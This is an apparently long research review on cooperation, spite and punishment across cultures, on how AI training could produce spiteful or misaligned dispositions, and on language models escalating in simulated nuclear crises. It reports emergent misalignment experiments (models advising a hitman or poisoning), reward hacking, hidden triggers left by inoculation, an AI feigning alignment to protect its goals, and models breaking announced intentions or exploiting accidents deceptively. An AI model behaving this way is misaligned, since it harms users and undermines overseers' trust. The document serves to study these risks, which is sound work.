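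Researchers disagree more about whether cultures differ much in cooperation. Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, combined 1,506 studies from 70 societies and found very little variation between them. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, gave the same simple choice to representative samples totalling over 50,000 people in 125 countries, and found that the share who cooperated ranged from 28% to 92%. They point out that most of the studies in the earlier analysis used students and Western samples, and that the games differed greatly between studies. Their own method makes countries easier to compare, although it relies on a single decision involving a donation to a climate charity. We can't learn much about punishment from either result.

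The differences in antisocial punishment seem to depend partly on whether the game is repeated. *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies* (Weber, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) compared students in the US, the UK, Morocco and Turkey who played only once. Moroccan and Turkish students contributed less, but mainly because they expected others to contribute less. They were about as willing as the American and British students to cooperate with cooperators, and their antisocial punishment was similar too. Players who meet only once cannot start a feud, so the larger differences among the sixteen cities may be partly due to revenge building up over ten rounds.

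In *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, where players could steal from each other, Indian players punished partners who had not stolen about ten times as much as American players did. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran two games in Southern Europe, where earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment. In the usual game, antisocial punishment again undermined cooperation. But when the smallest contribution determined what the whole group earned, players punished less and punishment worked well. The culture was the same in both games, so what people gain from cooperation can matter as much as their culture.

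The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* varied how many players cooperated and found that more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, the reverse of the pattern across countries. Perhaps antisocial punishment reduces cooperation, rather than low cooperation causing antisocial punishment.

A weak form of the first claim holds up. Cultures seem to differ in whom they punish and how readily, but there is little support for dividing them into tit-for-tat and Pavlovian cultures.

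### Does this affect real conflicts?

Andre and colleagues found that more cooperative countries tend to be more peaceful. These countries are also richer and better governed, and the researchers don't claim to know what causes what. Herrmann and colleagues found less antisocial punishment where the rule of law was stronger and people disapproved more of acts such as tax evasion and fare dodging. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, the economist Herbert Gintis connected low antisocial punishment with democracy, but China is an exception, because Chengdu had little of it too.

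Political institutions may well matter more than everyday habits of punishment. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that democracies very rarely fight each other, although researchers disagree about why. It also treats the two Koreas as almost a natural experiment. They were one country until the mid-twentieth century, yet the North now runs political prison camps and the South is a free country. This contrast weakens the case for predicting the risk of catastrophe from how students in Seoul play a cooperation game.

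### Honour and the end of feuds

In a culture of honour, people lose standing if they let an insult or injury pass. Herrmann and colleagues describe revenge as a human universal that is part of such a culture in many societies. In their experiment, players who received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, so they may have blamed the most generous players, who were the most likely to have punished a free rider. Uncertainty can make this worse. In *The cost of noise*, where chance partly determined whether a punishment took effect, players punished more, antisocial punishment rose, and cooperation did not improve.

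Honour can make a settlement impossible even without a previous wrong. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning a war over the resource, which is worth 100, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to A and 10 to B, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 90. But if B sees accepting less than half as a disgrace as bad as losing 45, and sees no disgrace in losing a war, even a share of 49 is worth only 4 to B, and it would rather fight. A will settle only for more than 50, so they fight, although B expects to lose.

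According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Imperial Japan's ideology arguably treated surrender as an unthinkable disgrace, and in 1945 its government refused to concede even after it had lost its navy and air force and an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima.

Honour can also protect the weaker side. If A's chance of winning were 65%, war would be worth 45 to A and 15 to B. If A knew that B would fight rather than accept less than half, A would do better to offer half, keeping 50, than to fight. B would also get 50, but without its sense of honour it might have had to settle for little more than 15.

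Many societies have had ways to end feuds without either side losing face, such as having the offender's family pay compensation to the victim's family. If A has done 10 units of harm to B, revenge in kind destroys another 10 and may start a feud. A payment of 10 destroys nothing, and it can still deter if it exceeds what A gained. Compensation works only if people see no shame in accepting it, and the two sides still have to agree on who did wrong and how much harm it caused.

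Ritual combat is closer to a lottery. Two champions fight under agreed rules, and both sides agree to accept the result. The loser may still prefer war, which was worth 30 in the example of the coin toss for a holy site, but will accept the result if breaking the agreement would bring a disgrace worse than losing 30. A sense of honour can therefore prevent a concession in one dispute and enforce a settlement in another, depending on whether people think it shameful to give way or to break an agreement.

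Modern societies mostly leave punishment to the state, and Herrmann and colleagues think the damage done by antisocial punishment helps explain why. They also suggest that informal punishment may work better alongside effective courts. Powerful AI systems or states may not be subject to any court, so they might need something like compensation more than most people do. The experiments don't show how well this would work, because players couldn't offer to make amends.

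### Values that people refuse to trade

A *sacred value* is one that its holder refuses to weigh against anything else. Fearon thought indivisible prizes were rarely important, but if two sides both hold a site sacred, neither will accept a share of it or payment for giving it up. The Temple Mount in Jerusalem, for example, is the holiest site in Judaism, and the Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest site in Islam, stands on it.

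In an ordinary dispute, A can win B over by raising its offer. But if B thinks A is trying to buy something that nobody should sell, a larger offer may only make B angrier. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites 2007 work by Jeremy Ginges and colleagues as evidence that rational bargaining over sacred values can easily backfire. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review of research by the anthropologist Scott Atran and others, warns that programmes to buy off committed fighters could also backfire, and that business-like negotiation would probably fail.

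Leaders who want to compromise may be killed for it. Egyptian president Anwar Sadat and Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin were both murdered by religious extremists from their own side who saw their peace agreements as a betrayal. Ordinary supporters of a conflict may not think mainly about its costs either. A study of young Israeli Jews, *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, concluded that support for violence had more to do with meaning and justice than with what violence would achieve.

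Still, people with strong values sometimes change their minds. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* reports that a warning that the conflict threatened Israeli democracy could shift the attitudes of non-religious Israelis. The warning appealed to something else they valued, without requiring them to put a price on it.

Whether a sacred value makes conflict likely depends mostly on how easily others can satisfy it, as it does for the modest preferences that developers might give an AI. Someone who holds human rights sacred can live with many possible societies, as long as nobody kills or tortures people in them, while someone who demands that everyone obey a long list of religious rules can accept very few.

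### Fanaticism and deserved suffering

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines a fanatic by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. It counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 and attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. These figures depend on debatable judgments about what to count and whom to call fanatical. One commenter objects that confident, supposedly rational worldviews can also lead to mass killing, and cites Indonesia in 1965–66, where killers with Western encouragement and intelligence support murdered between 500,000 and a million people.

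Fanaticism makes bargaining harder. Fanatics overestimate their chances of winning because they think God or history is on their side. People also find fanatics' threats easier to believe than their promises, since someone who thinks you are evil seems willing to kill you and unlikely to keep a bargain with you.

The worst outcome the essay describes is fanatics using advanced AI to punish their enemies forever. To find out how many people might approve, the researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who passed their quality checks. One question was whether, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. In the US and the UK, 18–20% agreed, compared with 51–57% in China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

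Many answers were inconsistent, so the researchers also counted only people who agreed, separately chose "forever" as the right length of punishment for the worst people, and said that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserved unbearable pain forever. That left 11–14% in the US, the UK and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

These numbers don't show what share of people would build a hell if they could. Some respondents may have clicked through quickly and meant only that they strongly disapprove of evil. The questions were abstract, and most religious believers would regard a man-made hell as blasphemy. The Pakistani data were especially poor because only 13% of respondents passed the checks.

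The comparison between countries is weaker still. The American and British samples came from one company and the other four from another. Even within the US, 39% of one company's sample were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of the other's. Some of the apparent difference between cultures could therefore be a difference between survey panels. Religion alone doesn't explain the pattern, since most respondents in both China and the UK were atheists or agnostics.

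Differences between individuals may be more informative than differences between countries. People who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on sadism (a modest correlation of 0.25) and on several measures of fanaticism (also modest, at 0.26 to 0.37). *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, a study of 40 countries, found that people who thought violence for a cause was acceptable were more willing to take part in it, and that this held across very different cultures.

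So the evidence for the second claim is stronger for fanaticism and sacred values than for everyday styles of punishment. Fanatical attitudes can also spread quickly. Less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust, so a country's ordinary habits of cooperation may be a poor guide to what its government will do a generation later.

### Would AI systems inherit these attitudes?

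Under the forum proposal, AI systems would learn a culture through inverse reinforcement learning, which uses people's behaviour to infer their preferences. If Weber and colleagues are right that the students in Morocco and the UK differed mainly in what they expected of others, such an AI might learn much the same preferences from both groups. How cooperatively it behaved would then depend on what it expected of its opponents. But if the method relied on the false assumption that everyone had the same expectations, the AI could learn selfish preferences from a student who was only pessimistic about others.

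Whether AI systems all learn the same culture may matter more than which one they learn. The proposal suggests that AIs sharing any one culture may get on well with each other, while only some cultures produce AIs that get on well with those from all the others. It also suggests, as speculation, that considerate Pavlovians are more adaptable, because they can notice that somebody dislikes their boundary-pushing and stop. A tit-for-tat AI might see a Pavlovian AI's first broken rule as malice. Torges raised the same problem about separately developed systems with different standards of fairness.

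Fanaticism could also do harm through AI systems that don't share it, since an AI aligned with a fanatic, like one aligned with a sadist, would carry out its user's wishes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* raises the possibility that an extremely sycophantic AI could create a hell without being asked, because its user expects one to exist. This scenario is very speculative, but the AI could act out of a wish to please its user, without wanting revenge.

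## How could training give AI systems these dispositions?

Training can reward spite and vengefulness, so an AI system might develop these traits even if no culture taught them. Developers repeatedly adjust a system towards whatever scores well, but they don't directly choose the motives it develops. Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce spite. Spite could win an agent better treatment from others or help it outrank its rivals. The agent could also copy spite from people, or draw the wrong lesson from training that seemed harmless.

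### Spite that changes what others do

In the dispute over 100, a spiteful A got 56.7 instead of 50 because B knew what A would accept. A's spite worked as a commitment device, since B believed that A was willing to accept the losses from a fight. Economists study this effect with "indirect evolutionary" models, in which agents act rationally on whatever preferences they have and selection favours the preferences whose owners earn the most. AI training could work similarly, with the training score in place of earnings.

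Suppose A and B fish the same lake, and each tonne sells for 12 minus the total number of tonnes they land. If each cares only about its own earnings, each lands 4 tonnes and earns 16. Suppose instead that a spiteful agent subtracts a quarter of the other's earnings from its own when deciding how much to fish.

| Who is spiteful? | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 16 |
| Only A, and B knows | 17.0 | 13.6 |
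| Only A, and B doesn't know | 15.75 | 14 |
| Both, and both know | 14.3 | 14.3 |

If B knows that A is spiteful, it expects A to fish more, so it cuts its own catch to 3.7 tonnes to keep the price up. A then lands 4.6 tonnes and earns more than it would have without spite. If B is spiteful too, A still earns more with spite (14.3) than without it (13.6). Selection therefore favours spite in both agents, and both end up earning less than if neither were spiteful. But if B can't tell that A is spiteful, B doesn't cut its catch, and A earns less than it would have without spite.

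The lake, like the game of Chicken, is an example of *strategic substitution*, which means that the more one side does, the less the other gains by doing the same. Macé and colleagues cite models by Possajennikov (2000) and by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) in which such environments can select for spite. They also cite Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), who found that selection doesn't favour caring about others' payoffs if nobody can observe it. This kind of spite is therefore most likely to be an advantage among AI systems that can inspect each other.

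### Spite that wins a ranking

Spite can also raise an agent's rank directly, even if nobody else notices it. Suppose A and B each score 50 on a task, and A can spend 5 points to destroy 15 of B's. If developers select each agent based only on its own score, attacking hurts A because its score drops to 45. If they keep whichever agent scores higher, A wins by attacking, 45 to 35. Once both agents learn to attack, they score 30 each and neither is ahead.

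In a larger group, the benefit of attacking depends on how many rivals A can hurt at once. Suppose developers keep agents that beat the average of the others. With three rivals, destroying 15 of one rival's points lowers their average by 5, which only offsets the 5 points A spent. With more than three, the same attack lowers A's standing relative to the average. But an attack that took 15 points from every rival would raise A's standing in a group of any size.

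Some researchers think people evolved hostility towards outsiders because groups competed for scarce resources or mates. Macé and colleagues suggest that training that ranks groups of agents against each other could produce similar hostility in AI systems.

### Copied spite and wrong lessons

An AI trained to imitate people may copy their desire for revenge. An AI could also learn spite from people who aren't spiteful. If a negotiator turns down a good deal because he misjudges the other side's interests, an AI that tries to infer his preferences might conclude that he wanted the other side to lose.

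An AI could also learn a useful habit and apply it too widely, as people seem to have done with revenge. An AI trained among agents that cheat might come to value hurting cheaters for its own sake. Training may favour simple rules, and "hurt whoever wronged you" is simpler than working out the best deterrent each time.

### Punishments that training never tests

Suppose training has produced agents that cooperate because each would punish a defector. Mild agents would take 3 points from a defector, harsh agents would take 3,000, and the punisher loses a tenth of the points it takes. If nobody defects, both kinds earn the same 3 points a round from cooperation, so training can't select against the harsh ones. Macé and colleagues make this point about grim trigger, the rule of defecting forever after a single defection.

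Very rare defections during training would hardly help. If one round in a million included a defection, punishing it would lower a harsh agent's score by an average of 0.0003 points per round. If developers inserted a defection into one round in a thousand, the average loss would be 0.3 points, a tenth of what the agent earns, which would be easy to detect in training. Without inserted defections, the system might first face a defection after it was in use, and that defection might be an accident.

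Early in training, agents may defect often and so be punished often. Training may reward harsh punishment at that stage because it deters others from defecting. The tendency to punish harshly could then persist unnoticed once all the agents cooperate. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful behaviour in them.

### Personas and emergent misalignment

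These mechanisms are hypotheses. The closest experiments test the broader question of whether a little training can give a language model a malicious character. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* loosely defines a persona as a collection of correlated propensities. Traits that go together in human writing may also go together in a model trained on it, so teaching the model one trait could bring out others. The center now emphasizes spite, sadism and punitiveness more than it used to, because it also considers motives for creating suffering outside conflict.

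In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on new examples) on 6,000 coding tasks in which each example answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model never did. When a user complained about her husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and near zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

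The apparent motive behind the flawed code seems to matter. When the users in the training examples requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, the resulting model didn't give harmful answers to the standard questions. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) also reports a pattern inside a model, called a "misaligned persona" feature, that controls the effect.

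Training examples don't have to be harmful to cause misalignment. Woodruff, in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, started from the observation that misaligned models tend to express unpopular tastes in music, art and architecture. Woodruff then trained GPT-4.1 to express such tastes, and it gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average. Training on popular tastes caused notably less misalignment, and the results were similar with a model from another company.

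A commenter asked whether the model had become evil or had only learned to say unpopular things. Another replied that some of the standard questions are requests for advice, and advice can be objectively harmful. This only partly answers the question, because terrible advice is usually unpopular too.

Learning to cheat on harmless tasks can have a similar effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was trained on over a thousand examples of exploiting flaws in how tasks such as writing poetry were scored. The model then produced fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. This matters because AI systems also learn to exploit flawed scoring in real training.

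### Training a model on personality tests

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, set out to create malicious personas. They took standard questionnaires for the Dark Triad, which is the Dark Tetrad without sadism (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), and trained models to give the highest-scoring answers. The smallest training set, for Machiavellianism, had only 36 items, and the combined set had about 140. They made eight versions of each of seven models, including "light" versions trained on the opposite answers.

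The table compares the original models with the versions trained on the 36 Machiavellian items.

| Measure | Original models | Machiavellian versions |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism on a different questionnaire (1–5) | 2.73 | 4.22 |
| Psychopathy on that questionnaire (1–5) | 2.16 | 3.86 |
| Freedom from pleasure at others' pain (1–5) | 4.64 | 2.39 |
| Approval of harm that most moral theories reject | 22% | 54% |
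| Approval of harm that serves a greater good | 50% | 71% |

The training examples contained no moral dilemmas, so the models did more than memorise answers. They also seem to have learned dark traits in general more than the particular trait they were trained on, since even the versions trained to be narcissistic or psychopathic scored highest on Machiavellianism. The light versions scored below the original models, which suggests that such training can make a persona either darker or lighter.

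However, nearly all the tests consisted of short answers to questionnaires and written scenarios. Lulla and colleagues admit that training had made the models so prone to brief replies that they were of limited use for anything else. A model that strongly agrees with cynical statements may not act cynically during a long task.

None of these experiments measures spite or punitiveness directly. Betley and colleagues had another AI model rate how harmful each answer was, which doesn't show whether the first model wanted anyone to be harmed. They describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, whereas a spiteful agent has the goal of frustrating others. Lulla and colleagues come closest by asking models about pleasure at others' pain, but the answers are self-reports. Their models also told more lies that hurt another player, but the liar always gained from them, so the lies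 could have been selfish.

A better test of spite would let a model give up something of its own to hurt someone who can't respond. Watson and colleagues ran this kind of test with people. A test of punitiveness could let the model choose how severely to punish a wrong, including when punishment no longer serves any purpose.

### Changing the scores and the data

The simplest countermeasure is to select agents by their own scores instead of their rank. In the ranking example, attacking B would then only lower A's score by 5 points. But this wouldn't remove spite in the lake example, where spite raised A's own earnings. Developers could also give A credit for what B earns. If A's score were its own earnings plus half of B's, A would score 24 without spite and slightly less than 23.9 with it, so it would no longer benefit from spite.

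Developers could also train AI systems on fewer zero-sum games, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. Macé and colleagues suggest replacing these with games that teach the same skills, except where competition serves a safety purpose, as when two AI systems debate so that a human can judge their claims. They acknowledge that developers would need to see that such changes don't significantly harm an AI's competitiveness, but they give no measurements of this effect.

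Developers could try to keep an AI from copying spite by removing vengeful examples from the training data and instructing the people who provide demonstrations to avoid spite. But a filter that looks for harmful content would have missed Woodruff's examples. Filtering out spite may also require discarding a lot of useful data, since the same transcript might show both skilful bargaining and a wish to humiliate the other side.

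Any bad examples that the filter misses will be a small part of the data, which may hide their effect without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that insecure code can cause emergent misalignment when it makes up far less than 75% of the examples, the minimum suggested by earlier work. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o looked fine on the usual questions, but when it was asked to format its answers like code, 22% were misaligned. Training with 5% insecure code also had some effect.

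In another test, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was ordinary recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. If spite worked the same way, an AI might pass every ordinary test and become spiteful only in situations that resembled the feuds in its training data, when spite would do the most harm.

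### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the bad examples in the training data but adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, which developers remove after training. Because the instruction already explains the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change. In one of the original experiments, every training answer was in Spanish and in capitals. When the training data included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. To inoculate against spite, developers might add "You enjoy seeing the other side lose" to training transcripts of a ruthless negotiator.

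The method can work very well. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from Anthropic, where the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% when training a production model. But the paper also lists several drawbacks. The method works only if the instruction can make the model show the bad behaviour. When a model learns by trial and error, the instruction may encourage it to try more bad strategies. The method can also weaken behaviour that developers wanted to keep. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that varying the wording of the instruction restores some of the wanted behaviour, but also some of the unwanted behaviour.

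Inoculation can also leave hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that leads it to identify as Hitler when a user asks for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, it did so 31% of the time. They inoculated ten copies of the model with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and in seven of them the rate fell to 1% or less. But when they gave the instruction again after training, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often had the same effect. A differently worded inoculation left far fewer triggers, so the results depend heavily on the wording.

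The triggers are weaker when a model learns from answers it wrote itself, which is closer to how companies probably use the method. In a test with false answers to trivia questions, repeating the instruction after training made 12% of GPT-4.1's answers misaligned, compared with 22% when it had learned from another model's answers. Related but harmless instructions no longer had any effect.

Researchers published several variants of the method in 2026:

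- **Inoculation adapters** replace the instruction with a small add-on to the model. Developers first train the add-on to show the bad trait, then attach it while the model learns its task, and finally remove it. In tests on nine combinations of models and traits, Riché and colleagues found that the basic version suppressed bad traits strongly and left fewer and weaker triggers, but also lost more of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Other versions kept more of the wanted behaviour but left more triggers. The average results are too uncertain to show how large the improvement is. Adapters also worked against hate speech, which the model refused to produce when asked, so they might suit spite in a model trained to refuse cruelty. But developers would have to build a spiteful add-on first.

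- **Stratified inoculation** uses the instruction only for examples that may contain the bad trait. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, picked out a clean 5% of the data, paired it with varied ordinary prompts, and repeated it until it made up a quarter of the training. Across six setups, this left less of the bad trait and kept more of the wanted one than ordinary inoculation. Mistakenly treating bad examples as clean brought much of the bad trait back, while the opposite mistake did little harm, so a filter should reject doubtful cases. The model still shows the bad trait if somebody asks for it. Requiring a password reduced this but didn't eliminate it.

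- **Inoculation with an invented word** marks the bad behaviour with a term that ordinary users won't type. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that every prompt containing the word still made the model more misaligned. Prompts that negated the instruction or used English synonyms for the word often did the same.

None of the studies above tested these methods on spite. A real user preparing for a hard negotiation might write something close to an instruction to enjoy the other side's losses, so this kind of trigger could be easy to set off by accident.

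### Would an early influence last?

Measures against spite may matter most if alignment fails, but only if their effects last. This may depend on how much the order of training matters. Suppose an AI first acquires rough motives that help it score well, such as "hurt whoever takes my points", and some of these later become lasting goals. Once the AI understands that it is being trained, it behaves well to protect those goals, and further training no longer changes them. In that case, an AI that never acquired such a spiteful motive might stay free of spite permanently. But developers would have to predict which motives a training environment produces and how these turn into goals. Critics such as Nate Soares argue that how motives turn into goals is highly unpredictable. Macé and colleagues think the debate is too undeveloped to settle the question.

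If the order of training hardly matters, an AI ends up with whatever goals best fit the scoring rule and the built-in tendencies of its network. Teaching the AI something early would then make little difference, but developers could still help by choosing a rule that doesn't reward harming rivals. This wouldn't work if the network's tendencies favour an AI that has an unrelated goal and only pretends to share its developers' aims, because such an AI would do well under any rule.

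Experiments give both sides some support. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The second round of training almost eliminated the misalignment that the first had caused. But with a prompt that resembled the code, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. Later training therefore removed most, but not all, of the effect of earlier training, and the effect of training against spite might fade in the same way. These models had no goals that they were trying to protect from further training, so the result is weak evidence about an AI that has such goals.

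Researchers have also had mixed success in predicting how training will change a model's dispositions. Emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who discovered it. But Woodruff noticed which tastes went with a malicious persona and correctly guessed that teaching a model those tastes would bring out the rest of the persona.

Another worry is that other pressures determine an AI's dispositions regardless of its early training. A perfectly rational agent's behaviour follows from its goals, beliefs and decision theory, so it has no separate tendency to escalate or forgive. If threats help an agent achieve almost any goal, enough training might teach every successful AI to make them. The Center on Long-Term Risk also accepts that its account of personas probably fits training on instructions better than training that rewards correct results, and the latter could become more important.

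This worry is more serious for some dispositions than for others. If threatening B reliably wins A more resources, strong competition may teach A to make threats whatever persona it started with, but it has less influence on A's motives. In a post on the group's research page, several of its researchers and their co-authors argue that rewards constrain what a model does much more tightly than why it does it. For example, two AI systems might get the same score for the same threat, even if one made it for the resources and the other because it enjoys B's fear.

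A's motives would matter once B had surrendered. If hurting B further brought no advantage and took almost no resources, competition would do little to make A either merciful or cruel. A's treatment of a defeated rival might never have affected its score in training, just as a harsh punishment that nobody triggers would not. That treatment would then depend on whatever motives training happened to leave A with.

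## How do current AI systems behave in disputes?

Researchers can't yet watch powerful AI systems fight over anything important, so they study today's language models in simulated disputes. They have had models lead nuclear powers, play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and fine each other for not contributing to a common fund. In several of these studies, the models readily threatened and escalated. But small changes to the set-up could make the same model look restrained or ruthless, so its dispositions are hard to determine.

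### Simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of eight simulated nations. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each simulation covered 14 days, and the models chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. Every model escalated at first, even when the simulation began without a crisis, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, but most of the models did, on rare occasions, choose extremely violent actions. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, was the worst in this respect.

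*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer simulated crises. In its simulation, Project Kahn, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, with each side leading a nuclear superpower. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

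At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step, and a rule that occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one turned that step into all-out war.

Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models rarely gave in, but this did not protect them from further threats by their opponents.

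Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and only the side that had one knew it was an accident. A contrite player would try to make amends. Payne instead quotes all three models planning to take advantage of an accident, for example by letting the opponent believe they were reckless. (The quotations can't show how often they did this.)

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 means tactical nuclear use and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. Someone who tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it almost too peaceful. However, there were only a few games of each kind, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from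 that of the storylines.

### A choice between peace and attack

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each period, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack, and the first attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are attacking alone, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked without attacking. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games in each of four versions.

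| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of periods | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can send messages | 42.5% |

In the basic version, nearly all the wars began in the first period, so the models weren't retaliating for anything. A purely selfish player could easily decide to attack too, so this doesn't mean the models were spiteful. Attacking gives a better outcome in any single period whatever the other side does, and the game then ends, so nobody can punish the attacker later.

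The increase with three agents may also be partly arithmetic. If two agents each have an independent 41% chance of attacking, 65% of games end in war. Adding a third identical agent raises this to 79%, even though no agent has become more warlike. This comparison is rough because some of the models were much more aggressive than others. Chupilkin also found that the models' private reasoning shifted towards fear of being attacked, so the third agent probably affected their choices too.

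Messages reduced the number of wars by about a third, although nothing stopped an agent from promising peace and then attacking. This is a larger reduction than theory predicts for selfish players, and it may depend on the models being fairly honest. In Payne's crises, Gemini did what it had announced only half the time. Claude was reliable when the stakes were low, but 70% of its mid-level escalations went further than it had said they would. If models learn that others often don't do what they announce, messages may stop helping.

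### Wording, language and nationality

Payne's and Chupilkin's studies used imaginary countries or unnamed agents. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real countries make a difference, using 151 scenarios and varying which state the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional or nuclear force, or to use either.

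The eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use an average of 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Seven chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose them more often for France and Pakistan. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use and a good adviser might take that into account. For example, a quarter of the answers they examined for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Still, if a model's willingness to threaten depends on whom it serves, it may not have one fixed tendency to make threats.

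*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier benchmark of seven models and 400 scenarios, in which the models' answers also varied substantially with the country researchers assigned.

The language of a prompt can matter even more than the country. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a fictional country called Alpha on the last move of a game. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and its opponent can't retaliate. Launching guarantees victory in every version, but in one version Alpha is so far ahead that it will win without launching. Each model played each version 30 times in each of four languages.

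Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched an unnecessary strike in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese runs. When Alpha would otherwise lose, its launch rate was nearly as high in Japanese as in English. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched an unnecessary strike in 53% of the English runs, 13% of the Japanese runs, and all of the French and Portuguese runs. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

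The language the model reasoned in seems to have mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent asked Claude in English whether to launch the unnecessary strike, it launched 37% of the time if told to reason in Japanese and 93% of the time if told to reason in English. With no instruction about which language to reason in, it had launched 40% of the time, so telling it to use the language it was probably already using more than doubled the launch rate.

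These studies cover decisions to strike or threaten, so they don't show how language or nationality would affect the share a model demands when it bargains.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare them.

| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single multiple-choice question about each crisis | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
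| Payne | A long crisis against another model | Reached tactical nuclear use in 64% of its games, but never deliberately chose all-out war |
| Touchent | The last move of a game against a defenceless opponent | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. A model made about 16 decisions in an average game of Payne's. If each had carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 28% of games would have included at least one use. That is less than half of 64%, so the situation must have mattered too. Touchent's instructions also didn't mention casualties and said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, so launching was close to following instructions.

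### Repeated games and bargaining

Payne and Alloui-Cros entered language models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). The models' opponents included tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov players, and successful players became more common over time. Across nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini retaliated against defectors and exploited players who cooperated too readily. OpenAI's models were more forgiving and kept cooperating, so they did very badly among hostile players.

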